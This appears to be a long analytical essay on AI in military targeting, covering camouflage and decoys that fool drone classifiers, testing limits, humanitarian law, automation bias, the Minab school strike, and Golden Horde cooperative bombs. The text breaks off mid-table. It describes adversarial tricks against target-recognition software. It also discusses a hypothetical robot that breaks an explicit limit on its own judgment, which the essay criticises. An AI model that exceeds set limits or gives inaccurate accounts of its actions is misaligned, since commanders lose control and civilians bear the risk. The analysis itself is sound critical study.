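An enemy can also deliberately change how the battlefield looks. In June 2026, Russian military vehicles appeared with vivid stripes as Ukraine stepped up AI-assisted drone strikes on Russian supplies. Todd Humphreys, a researcher at RNL, a navigation laboratory at the University of Texas, says in the lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the vehicles "no longer look, to the AI classifier, like the images it was trained on". Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy explains in Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* that software learns to associate colours and markings, as well as shapes, with particular targets.

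Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only until developers retrain the software. Neither side has published figures on whether the stripes work. If they do, the immediate result is that the attacker misses a lorry, which doesn't hurt any civilians. Retraining could be more dangerous for civilians, if software trained to identify oddly painted lorries as targets also identifies more civilian lorries as targets.

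Decoys cause the opposite mistake, because the weapon finds a target that isn't there. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) describes dummy tanks in Ukraine that range from canvas on wooden frames to inflatable models that imitate heat and radar signatures. So adding a heat sensor to a camera doesn't always solve the problem. RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields* (2024) quotes the air power specialist Justin Bronk, who thought the painted aircraft were probably meant to fool drones that use simple image recognition.

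Closer inspection often reveals that a target is a decoy. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine and Russia increasingly using advanced tank decoys*, a Ukrainian drone inspected what looked like a group of T-72 tanks and found rounded corners and missing details. But a cheap weapon that attacks at the first match skips this inspection. The Modern War Institute at West Point argues that the spread of such weapons increases the need for decoys that are "good enough". An attack on a decoy usually wastes the munition, and the explosion still endangers people living nearby.

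### What tests can show about rare errors

Tests are good at revealing frequent mistakes in conditions like those of the test, but much worse at ruling out rare ones. Suppose engineers show a weapon 300 vehicles that are not tanks, and it flags none of them. Even if the trials are independent and realistic, the engineers can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. A 1% error rate would still mean ten false alarms among the 1,000 vehicles in the worked example. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a mistake.

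Large tests often contain fewer independent trials than they appear to. The 3,316 frames that Liezenga and colleagues used came from only 80 videos, and a second frame of the same lorry adds little information. Shaya warns that radar images of a vehicle taken from neighbouring directions are nearly duplicates. If researchers divide such images at random into training and test sets, the software is tested on almost the same images it was trained on.

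Developers can also fool themselves by testing many versions and reporting the best one. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) reports an average accuracy of about 95% on MSTAR, a standard set of radar images of military vehicles, but warns that the version with the best test result often does worse on new data. Scores on MSTAR are also suspect because software can use the background to identify the vehicle. Shaya found that with the vehicle and most of its surroundings blanked out, software still identified 73.3% of the vehicles from a narrow frame of background. Guessing would have scored 10%.

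Developers can run thousands of trials cheaply in simulation, but the simulator may be wrong, so passing 30,000 simulated trials shows only that a weapon works in the simulation. In *Combining SAR Simulators*, software trained on images from one simulator scored 80.6%, while software trained on images from another scored 86.4%.

Engineers can work through the ways each part of a machine that follows explicit rules might fail. Alblas and colleagues explain that this is not feasible for trained image software, because the number of possible pictures is practically unlimited. Testers have to rely on a finite sample, which can't include a paint pattern the enemy hasn't invented yet. A failure of this kind would also affect every weapon running the same software. Testing can therefore support a claim such as "this weapon rarely attacks anything but tanks in open desert in clear weather", but not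 the broader claim that it rarely attacks anything but tanks.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

An attack can be unlawful even if the weapon recognizes its target perfectly. International humanitarian law imposes three main duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks, and sensor data can help them meet some of these duties more than others.

Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at that moment. Sensors can supply most of what a commander needs to know about a tank at the front, though an abandoned wreck may have the same outline. They can supply much less about a hotel where troops are sleeping or a bridge that the enemy is about to cross, two of the ICRC's examples, because these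 become targets through what people are doing or planning there. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that an object normally used by civilians is civilian. Designers could try to build in this presumption by making the weapon attack only when its sensor data closely match a target type. A stricter threshold can reduce doubt about whether an object is a lorry, but not the legal doubt about what people are using it for.

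Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate part of the harm by counting the people it detects near the target and calculating how far the blast will reach. It may miss a family in a cellar, and it can't easily foresee the effects on a hospital that depends on the power line next to the target. The advantage is even harder to measure. Destroying a radar may be worth far more an hour before an air raid than an hour after it, and nothing in the radar's signal shows whether the raid is still to come. A commander could enter a value for the target before launch, but it might be out of date by the time of the strike. The law also gives no formula for "excessive". Keeping the weapon away from civilians avoids most of these difficulties, because there is then little harm to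 weigh.

Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to minimise civilian harm. They must also warn civilians when circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Machines can carry out some of these duties. A drone that broke off its attack whenever it detected a person or a civilian vehicle beside the target might have spared the farmer on the tractor, and it might have reacted faster than a tired supervisor. This safeguard would not have helped the three people in Zaporizhzhia if the drone's camera never picked them up.

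The ICRC considers that such features do not by themselves satisfy the duty. The duty also covers the choice of weapon. If another weapon would let a person stop the attack and so reduce harm to civilians, the law may require the commander to use it. A sensor can't make that comparison, because it depends on what other weapons the brigade had available and whether their radio links worked.

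## What a human approval adds

An approval can prevent a wrongful attack only if the person who gives it can notice the mistake and refuse. An officer who sees a tractor parked beside the targeted rocket launcher can call off the attack. If the screen shows only a map symbol and a button, the officer has little basis for refusing, even though there is still a human in the loop.

Some approvals already come close to the second case. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer in a Georgetown law journal, describes C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator must certify each target, but a former operator said the job starts to "reach the limits of what humans can react to". Such a rushed approval does little harm when the target is a mortar round in flight, because few harmless things resemble one, but it would matter much more if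 the target were a lorry, which could be civilian.

### Knowledge, time and the power to refuse

To decide rather than just confirm the system's proposal, the approver has to know what the object is, why somebody considers it a target, how old the evidence is and who else is nearby. Some of this information has to come from outside the system that proposed the target. If the software labels a vehicle as a tank and the screen shows only the label, the approver has nothing to check it against.

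The approver also needs time. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom DiNapoli cites, argues that a decision to kill is legitimate only if a trained, well-informed and accountable person has had enough time to deliberate. The time needed depends on the target. Half a minute may be enough for a tank in an open field, but it can take days of watching a building to find out what people use it for.

Finally, a refusal has to stop the attack, and the approver has to be free to refuse. An officer whose commander counts strikes per day may rarely reject one, even with a working "reject" button.

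Several organisations have tried to put such conditions into a definition of "meaningful human control", a phrase that entered the UN talks in 2014. DiNapoli compares four of these definitions. The strictest comes from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who oppose autonomous weapons. It requires full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to abort the attack quickly. The Center for a New American Security asks for informed and conscious decisions, tested weapons and trained operators, but not for a way to abort. Read strictly, the committee's definition would exclude long-range missiles that nobody can recall, which armed forces have used for decades.

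Armies could test whether approvers catch mistakes by including requests known to be wrong and counting how many are refused. Airports test X-ray screeners this way by adding images of weapons to the scans of ordinary luggage. Without such a test, it is hard to tell whether an approver who never refuses is receiving excellent requests or has stopped checking them.

### Twelve requests in one minute

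In a hypothetical case, one officer approves attacks for a group of drones searching for tanks. The officer needs 30 seconds per request to study a picture and check the map for civilians and friendly troops. Twelve requests spread over an hour are easy to handle, since they take six minutes in total. If all twelve arrive within one minute and the drones cannot wait any longer, the officer can examine only two, and must either refuse the other ten or approve them as a block without examining them.

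Suppose half the requests are wrong, about the same share as in the earlier example of a district with 20 tanks and 1,000 other vehicles. Suppose also that a 30-second check catches nine out of ten mistakes and never rejects a real tank. The table gives the average results.

| What the officer does | Tanks approved | Other vehicles approved |
|---|---|---|
| Examines all twelve in six minutes | 6 | 0.6 |
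| Examines two and refuses ten | 1 | 0.1 |
| Examines two and approves ten as a block | 6 | 5.1 |
| Spends five seconds on each and catches half the mistakes | 6 | 3 |
| Approves all twelve without looking | 6 | 6 |

With block approval, a person formally approves every attack, but this saves fewer than one of the six wrongly identified vehicles. Refusing the ten is much safer for civilians but leaves five of the six enemy tanks untouched. A commander whose troops those tanks are attacking will not accept that for long.

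Six officers could examine all twelve requests within the minute. Letting requests wait helps only if the rush is short. If twelve keep arriving every minute, a single officer falls behind by ten requests a minute. After ten minutes, 100 requests are waiting, and the next picture the officer opens is more than eight minutes old. The vehicle in it may have driven away, or a bus may have pulled up beside it.

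### How often people accept a wrong answer

The table assumes that the officer judges each picture independently. In practice, automation bias makes people too ready to accept the software's answer.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them to important events but sometimes failed to. When it failed, they responded correctly to 59% of the events, compared with 97% for students without the aid. The aid also sometimes gave a wrong instruction that the other instruments contradicted, and students followed it about two thirds of the time.

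Holbrook and colleagues tested a task closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). Volunteers briefly saw a series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one again without its mark and had to identify it as enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the volunteers could change their answer. When the robot disagreed, they usually changed it. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

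One common proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's. The volunteers did this and still deferred to the software. However, their task was hard and relied on memory, so they could not look again, unlike an officer with a live picture.

Knowing something about AI doesn't reliably help either. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course could therefore move officers from slight distrust of AI to relying on it too much.

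None of these experiments tested serving officers choosing real targets. Officers have more training than students, but they are also more tired and have superiors waiting for an answer. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) warn in *Meaningful Human Command* that operators can also trust a machine too little, which loses them its benefits and often adds to their workload.

Careful human review can make target identification much more accurate. According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated, human analysts correctly identified 84% of objects, while the Maven targeting software managed about 60%, and less than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Maven has probably improved since then. But with figures like those, analysts who defer to the software will make more mistakes than if they relied on their own judgment.

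### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed (Egypt Independent), while a UN mission counted 157 dead (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Two American officials told The Intercept that a preliminary US military investigation had found that the United States carried out the attack (*Pentagon Report*, 2026).

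The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base. A Washington Post analysis of satellite pictures, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that workers had added separate entrances by early 2016 and that a play area was visible from 2017. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, adds that brightly painted walls and a football pitch appear in pictures from 2018. An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. According to The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, investigators found two central failures, which were that the note was missed and that the systems did not share data.

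Software helped turn such records into a list of targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven as a program that combines data, identifies the most important targets and helps choose weapons for them. Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not directly create targets and instead helps identify points of interest. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site.

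The American officials behind the September reports blamed outdated intelligence and too much reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, according to CCTV. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds a third cause from the unpublished review: cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

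Both accounts can be true. If the staff relied on Maven to notice stale records and Palantir had never promised that it would, nobody was checking for them. An earlier report, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, said the first speculation about AI was wrong. That is also consistent with both accounts if it means that people failed to correct the record and the software passed it on.

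The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October, according to EconoTimes. Investigators sent them to Central Command in April, and an official told Egypt Independent that publication was delayed because failures going back years needed further investigation. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026).

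The strike shows that an attack can involve many people and still rely on information that has been wrong for a decade. More time at the same screen might not have helped, because the analyst's note was in another system. The approver needed a recent picture and a reason to look at it closely, since the school stood next to a military compound or even inside it.

The workload may have made a close look less likely. American and Israeli forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people shared the work and had prepared targets for years, so each decision could have taken longer than that. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that planners also added hundreds of locations to the lists in the weeks before the war, and that it is unclear whether the school was one of them.

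The public record doesn't show who approved this target, what that person saw or how long the check took. David Petraeus, a retired general, told a conference in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he had not witnessed it. Without those details, nobody outside the investigation can say whether the approver trusted Maven too much or would have made the same mistake with a paper file. Armed forces made such mistakes before they had this software. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Washington blamed outdated maps and databases. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the two countries attacking Iran had hit 13,000 targets by the end of the first month, and one known error doesn't show how often others happened.

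Minab is also poor evidence for removing human approval, because an autonomous weapon given the same coordinates would have hit the same building. A person looking at a current image would at least have had a chance of seeing a playground.

Approval also affects who gets the blame. DiNapoli gives the example of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew. Safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, but nobody who developed or introduced the system faced any known consequences. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame in this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An officer who approves a target from a faulty database is in much the same position.

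### When an AI agent prepares the decision

At Minab, people and disconnected databases determined what the approver could know. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) argues that AI agents will increasingly determine what approvers can know. These agents use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to break a goal into smaller tasks, carry them out with other software and check the results, without waiting for instructions at each step.

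A commander might tell such an agent that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and ask it to find out which. The agent decides which cameras to use, how to reconcile conflicting reports and when its confidence is high enough to answer. If its memory records that tree shade altered a vehicle's colour last time, it might accept lower confidence this time. Older software passes a case to a person at a preset threshold. Even if an agent's programmers write such a rule, the language model interprets it.

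Davidovic concludes that a person who approves the agent's final recommendation contributes too little. In this view, human judgment counts only if it helps explain why the army hit this target and not another. Davidovic compares the approver to a prosecutor who signs a charge because the police said the suspect was near the scene and owned the right type of gun. The police didn't mention that video confirms the suspect's alibi, and that omission explains the mistake.

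The comparison is good, and it fits Minab closely, where the analyst's note corresponds to the missing alibi. But it also shows that the problem is older than AI agents, since staff officers have always filtered what commanders see. A commander can ask either a staff officer or an agent what was left out, though the agent's answer may not reflect what it did. Prosecutors can also demand the whole file. An approver who can order a new picture and refuse approval because of it still affects who dies, even if the agent drew up the list.

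Davidovic answers that people cannot follow an agent's many decisions in real time, so any supervision would need another AI system, which would itself interpret what it observes. This argument is convincing for supervision of the whole process but less convincing for a check on the result, because the approver then has to examine one building and not every step that led to it. An important limitation of this check is that it cannot reveal a better target or a warning that the agent never reported.

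It is uncertain how far armies have gone in adopting such agents. Davidovic's main example is Lattice, a battle-management system from Anduril, but the paper says there is no public evidence that a language model runs it. The Pentagon's intentions are clearer, since its January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents that help "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic and wants governments to stop treating human approval as the main safeguard. Instead, they should test agents together with their users, build in limits that don't depend on a language model's interpretation, and decide how far removed human judgment may be from the result. The risk is that armies will drop human approval as "window-dressing" but put off the tests.

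### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues in Australia also think that governments ask too much of the person at the end of the kill chain. They want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", modelled on mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, and lets them decide how. Control, as they define it, requires an operator who can observe the machine and intervene. They raise the usual objections that jamming can cut the operator's link to the machine and that events may move too fast for the operator to intervene.

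They illustrate the idea with an invented robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to favour concealment and to report back if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. Its request for permission doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway because the commander's main purpose was to save the soldier. The commander later approves the decision.

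The example is persuasive for ambulances, but the same behaviour would be alarming in an attack. If a drone lost contact and exceeded its limits because it judged that the commander would want the target destroyed, a later approval could not undo any deaths. The sensible rule for weapons is that a machine which reaches its limit and can't ask for permission should stop. Hepworth and colleagues say the machine must stay within assured bounds, but they count it as a success when their robot breaks an explicit one.

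Command describes how armies assign responsibility better than control does. A commander answers for a patrol that is out of radio contact, even though the commander isn't supervising it. But a human subordinate earns that freedom partly through mutual trust, and the paper accepts that a machine can't return trust. A lieutenant can also recognise that an order no longer makes sense, and know that the commander wouldn't want a playground hit. So command is a good test of whether someone set clear limits and will answer for the outcome but, like other forms of upstream control, a poor test of whether anybody knew what was at the target when the weapon struck.

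### What DiNapoli means by control

DiNapoli shares much of this dissatisfaction. He wants the Pentagon to stop talking about loops, because the phrase "human in the loop" applies whether the officer is alert or asleep. He would still keep meaningful human control, but define it more simply. Control is generally meaningful, he writes, if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes".

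People can exercise this control during design and testing as well as during an attack, and DiNapoli does not require that they be able to intervene after launch. He considers such a rule too narrow and contrary to what states already do. His version of control is therefore much closer to the Australians' command than to the version of control they criticise, which assumes direct oversight. The main difference is that DiNapoli considers control without understanding an illusion, while Hepworth and colleagues would not always try to predict what the machine will do, and would shape its choices through limits and preferences.

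He would also apply the standard to software that helps find and propose targets, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover. This is the most useful part of his proposal, because Minab involved that kind of software and, as far as anyone has reported, no autonomous weapon.

DiNapoli's position conflicts most with Davidovic's on understanding. DiNapoli thinks the United States "should and must" use AI to develop targets, under clear standards. If Davidovic is right that nobody can follow how an agent selects its evidence, some of that AI would fail DiNapoli's own test. He could answer that a user need only understand the outcome, but then the standard has to define how much understanding is enough. "Understand" could mean knowing that the software is usually right, or knowing why it proposed a particular building. An officer who approves ten requests as a block may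 well understand them in the first sense.

The second meaning is hard to satisfy but not impossible. The approver at Minab, whoever it was, presumably had the power to refuse and so change the outcome, but evidently did not know that the record was out of date. A targeting system could display the date of the latest picture and the name of the person who last confirmed the building's use, and block approval until somebody had obtained a new picture and confirmed the use again. That would slow down a campaign that hits 1,000 targets in a day, and commanders would have to choose between the check and the speed.

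## How cooperative munitions change the decision

In the earlier example of twelve requests in one minute, each drone found a target by itself and sent its own request for approval. Cooperative munitions exchange data in flight and divide the targets among themselves. An officer might get one request for the whole group, or approve a list of targets before launch and get no request at all, even if the munitions swap targets on the way. Golden Horde, a US Air Force programme that dropped twelve cooperating bombs in three tests in 2020 and 2021, left a fairly full public record of how this is supposed to work.

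### What the munitions do for one another

The usual targeting process limits a munition to one preprogrammed target, according to Aviation Week's *Small Bombs, Jet-Powered Decoys To Demo Semi-Autonomy*. If the enemy shoots the munition down, its target survives. If another weapon has already destroyed the target, the munition hits it anyway.

Cooperative munitions share what they detect, so one can attack a target that only another has detected. In AFCEA's *Air Force Advances Weapons That Collaborate*, Colonel Garry Haase, who directed munitions research at the Air Force Research Laboratory, describes a group in which only one or two members carry the more advanced sensors, while others might act as decoys. If the group loses a member, another can take over its target.

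A group of munitions can also avoid striking the same target twice. DSIAC's *The Air Force Wants to Unleash a Robotic “Golden Horde” on Adversaries* (December 2019) gives the example of three missiles sent at one target. If the first destroys it, the other two search a list of alternatives for targets they can still reach.

Finally, the munitions can time their flights to arrive together, which gives the enemy less time to react after the first explosion. This conflicts with avoiding waste, because it leaves no time to check whether the first munition succeeded before the others hit. Planners have to decide which matters more for each target.

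BAE Systems gives an example that combines several of these functions. Twelve bombs are heading for one location when new intelligence arrives. Four continue, four divert to a second location, and four go to a newly identified third. It matters a great deal whether a person or a machine identified the third location, but the company does not specify which.

### Twelve munitions and twelve targets

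Armed forces want munitions to cooperate so that their hits are spread across more targets. Suppose twelve munitions search an area that contains twelve targets. Each picks a target at random, without information about the others' choices, and every munition hits. The chance that a particular target escapes all twelve is (11/12)¹², or about 35%. On average, about four targets are left untouched, while some others are hit two or three times.

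If the munitions divide the targets among themselves, they hit all twelve. That is about 50% more than the same number of munitions with the same warheads would hit if each selected a target at random. With random selection, an army would have to launch 29 munitions to bring the average number of untouched targets below one.

The comparison exaggerates the advantage against stationary targets, because a planner can assign one munition to each before launch. Cooperation helps when something changes during the flight. If air defences shoot down three of twelve munitions with fixed assignments, three targets survive, and they may be the most important. A cooperating group that loses three munitions also leaves three targets untouched, but it can reassign the remaining nine so that the least important targets are the ones left.

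### One mistake, twelve strikes

Sharing data can also spread a mistake. Suppose each identification has a 5% chance of being wrong. If twelve munitions identify their targets separately and their mistakes are unrelated, they make an average of 0.6 wrong strikes per attack. If one munition identifies a column of vehicles and the other eleven rely on that identification, the average is still 0.6, but all twelve strikes are wrong in 5% of attacks and none are wrong in the rest.

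| | Separate identification | Shared identification |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong strikes | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Attacks with no wrong strikes | 54% | 95% |
| Attacks with one or two wrong strikes | 44% | None |
| Attacks with three or more wrong strikes | 2% | 5%, and always twelve |

A commander who compares only the average number of mistakes will see no difference between shared and separate identification, and one who counts attacks without any mistakes will prefer shared identification. But when munitions share an identification, one mistake could destroy an entire aid convoy. If twelve munitions identify their targets separately, the chance that all of them are wrong is about one in four quadrillion.

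That last figure is far too optimistic for real weapons, because identical munitions may all make the same mistake even if they don't exchange data.

Exchanging data could also catch mistakes if the munitions compare what they detect instead of adopting one member's conclusion. If three of them examine a vehicle and the group attacks only when at least two identify it as a target, the chance of a wrong attack falls from 5% to about 0.7%. This again assumes that their mistakes are unrelated, so the real improvement would be smaller. A group with good sensors on only one or two members, like the one Haase describes, has fewer independent observations to compare.

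A person can check one shared identification faster than several separate ones. The officer in the earlier example, who needed six minutes to examine twelve pictures, could examine a single shared picture in 30 seconds. If the officer again catches nine out of ten mistakes, the chance of twelve wrong strikes falls from 5% to 0.5%. The check requires a working link to the group and someone to look at the picture before the attack.

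### Golden Horde

Golden Horde grew out of Gray Wolf, an AFRL project to develop a cheap cruise missile. According to AFCEA, Will Roper, who was then in charge of buying the Air Force's weapons, challenged the researchers to move faster by trying their cooperative technology on a weapon already in service. They chose the Small Diameter Bomb, a guided glide bomb made by Boeing. The technology was meant to help groups of weapons survive enemy defences and destroy more targets.

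AFRL's *Golden Horde Colosseum* compares the software to an American football team. A "play" is a group behaviour that the weapons switch on or off under predefined conditions. Planners give the weapons a "playbook" of acceptable plays for the mission. Haase describes a group of weapons that, on its way to the main target, detects a new threat. If the threat has a higher priority, two members leave to attack it and the rest continue.

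Writing the plays was difficult. In September 2020, after more than a year of development, the Air Force was still working out how to create playbooks for real combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Brigadier General Heath Collins, who ran its weapons programmes, said it needed to learn more about how the idea would apply to particular weapons and targets.

The first test took place on 15 December 2020, when an F-16 released two modified bombs. AFRL (2021) reported that the bombs communicated with each other and detected a GPS jammer. A planner had loaded rules beforehand under which the jammer was not a top-priority target, so the bombs skipped it and identified the two top-priority targets instead.

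Neither bomb hit those targets, because somebody had loaded the wrong software and the new commands did not reach the navigation system. Both bombs fell on a fail-safe location instead. Steven Stockbridge, the programme's principal investigator, said he was "very pleased" with the test, because the cooperative parts had worked and the cause of the failure was clear.

This was a fair judgment for a first test, and it is reassuring that the bombs fell on a fail-safe point when their new instructions did not reach them. But the fault shows a weakness of dividing targets among a group of munitions. Once one munition is assigned to a target, the others leave it alone. If that munition then goes somewhere else, as both did here, nothing hits the target and the group may still treat it as covered.

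On 19 February 2021, an F-16 released four bombs that, according to AFRL (2021), identified a "pop-up" target, assigned themselves to several targets and struck them at coordinated times. AFRL said the technology lets weapons respond to changes "without real-time human intervention".

The last test took place on 25 May at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where two F-16s released six bombs. According to AFRL (2021), a ground station sent the group a new high-priority target during the flight. Two bombs struck one location at the same time, and another two coordinated to attack two separate targets. AFRL said the test met all three of its objectives.

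Those objectives concerned communication, retargeting and timing. AFRL's announcements give no misidentification rate, and twelve bombs would have been far too few to measure a low one. So the tests are good evidence that bombs can divide targets among themselves and arrive together, but very little evidence about whether a group would recognise a target correctly when civilian vehicles are nearby.

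### What the bombs could not choose

AFRL classifies the weapons as semi-autonomous, but it has given two different reasons. In its account of the first test, it said the bombs were semi-autonomous because they follow predefined rules and use only approved plays. The Pentagon's directive, however, bases the classification on who selects the targets, and an autonomous weapon can also follow predefined rules.

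The other reason fits the directive much better. According to *Golden Horde Colosseum*, the weapons would attack only targets or specific target groups that a person had selected during mission planning. The rules also specified what the weapons should do if they found no acceptable option. *AFRL, Defense Innovation Unit launch new phase of Golden Horde Vanguard program* (Sprague, 2021) repeated the limit on targets while describing weapons that could operate "without direct human control".

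The test announcements do not make fully clear how this limit worked, or how a planner could have selected a pop-up target in advance. The planner may have listed a specific object that the testers then switched on during the flight, in which case a person chose the target. Or the planner may have listed only a type of object, which would mean the bombs chose the target themselves, unless only one object in the area could match that type.

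The target sent from the ground in the third test also doesn't fit a rule that people select every target during planning. It is easier to reconcile with the directive, which allows an operator to select a target after launch. The important question is whether a person chose this target and had enough information to do so.

BAE Systems goes further than AFRL and describes the weapons as limited by "human-in-the-loop" rules that people define beforehand. But rules written before launch, however strict, are upstream control because they don't let anyone refuse a particular strike.

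The original idea involved people more. In DSIAC's 2019 account, missiles whose target had already been destroyed would recommend new targets, which a person could approve or refuse. In the second test, fourteen months later, the bombs assigned themselves to targets. The Air Force may have seen these as two uses of the same technology, but the person's role is very different in each.

### What followed the tests

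AFRL had said after the first test that it did not plan to field the technology on this bomb. It also cancelled demonstrations with decoys and turned to the Colosseum, a simulation in which companies could test their own software. In June 2021, General Arnold Bunch, the head of Air Force Materiel Command, called Golden Horde a success but said that "in and of itself, we're not going to make a program of record", meaning a regular procurement programme (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Despite Golden Horde Success, USAF Not Ready to Make Technology Program*). Simulation was cheaper than dropping bombs, and the Air Force still wanted to find out what it would gain from the technology.

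The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave contracts to six companies to compete in the simulation, Sprague reported. The Georgia Tech Research Institute and a team from AFRL also took part. The plan was to hold a contest every quarter and let the winners fly their software on drones in 2022. That November, Kirsten Baldwin, a senior Air Force technology official, said on a Defense News broadcast that Golden Horde was "closing down". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that lessons from Golden Horde would go to the Colosseum and to Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a programme for uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighters under the direction of the fighters' pilots.

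Those aircraft began testing with weapons in February 2026, according to Air Force Materiel Command. In November, AFRL and a combat unit flew another uncrewed aircraft, the XQ-67A, over a Nevada test range (Singsit, 2026, *AFRL, ACC fly XQ-67A drone to test autonomous teaming*). Neither programme shows that cooperating bombs have entered service, because aircraft can fly as a team while a pilot still chooses the targets.

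The Air Force is still interested in cooperative munitions. Its 2026 budget plan includes $600 million for large numbers of cheap weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Budget Plan Seeks to Boost Munitions*. A related programme pays for flight tests of "collaborative autonomy behaviors". The two efforts complement each other, because dividing up targets saves more munitions when more are in the air.

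Ukraine may be ahead of the United States in actually using cooperative munitions. *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) states that Ukraine already uses drone swarm systems and urges NATO to follow quickly. In the Ukrainian attacks described earlier, though, a person reportedly picked the position, and the drones decided the order and timing.

### Operators against a cooperative controller

Long before Golden Horde, AFRL researchers tested whether people could coordinate a group of munitions themselves (Carretta, Warfield and Patzek, 2009, *Manual and Cooperative Control Mission Management Methods for Wide Area Search Munitions*). Twelve men who worked at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio each used a laptop to direct 4, 8 or 16 simulated munitions against targets on a map. The researchers based the simulation on the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a search munition that the Pentagon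 developed but never fielded.

In manual mode, the operator matched a munition to a target and authorised that attack, and the munition flew straight there. The operator then went on to the next pairing. In cooperative mode, software coordinated the munitions to arrive at nearly the same time, but the operator still had to authorise every pairing of munition and target before any attack began.

With sixteen munitions, operators hit almost as many high-priority targets with the cooperative controller as by hand, an average of 12.3 compared with 12.5. In the arithmetic above, dividing the targets raised the number of hits by half. The controller produced no such gain here because operators in manual mode were already dividing the targets themselves. A person with a working link can avoid duplicate strikes as well as software can, at least with sixteen munitions on a laptop.

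The controller did much better on timing and effort. With sixteen munitions, operators took 50% longer to plan by hand, and the spread in arrival times was three times as wide. On a standard workload questionnaire, operators scored the task at 51 by hand and 21 with the controller. They rated their ability to make a simultaneous attack with sixteen munitions at 1.5 out of 5 by hand and 3.8 with the controller.

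The cooperative attacks took about twice as long from authorisation to the last strike, because some munitions had to fly longer routes to arrive with the others. Carretta and colleagues treat this delay as a trade-off for a simultaneous attack. It also matters to anyone near the target, because the situation has about twice as long to change after a person approves the attack.

The study provides little evidence about mistakes. Carretta and colleagues had intended to compare false alarms, but the operators made only two in 648 trials. The men had still pictures of the potential targets on a poster beside the laptop, which probably made identification easier than it would be in war. They rated their confidence at 4.75 out of 5 on average. The experiment did not test whether operators would catch a wrong identification that the software had spread to all sixteen munitions.

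The results therefore support letting cooperative software plan the routes and timing, which spares the operator most of the work, while a person approves each target. They don't support removing that approval, because the operator approved the targets in both modes.

### What a person approves when the group divides the targets

In August 2026, the drone software company Auterion demonstrated a strike by five small drones on an old British tank in Maryland. An operator selected five points on an image of the tank and pressed one button. The drones, which carried chalk instead of explosives, then flew 200 metres and hit the side of the tank. Bloomberg watched the demonstration, and InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) contains a Ukrainian translation of its report. One approval covered five strikes, but what the operator approved is clear because all five drones went to a tank on the screen.

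The decision is harder if a group of munitions can change its plan. In a hypothetical case, a commander approves an attack by twelve bombs on twelve parked military vehicles, with a list of alternative targets in case some of the vehicles have left. The table shows four changes that could happen after launch.

| Change after launch | Did a person select the target? |
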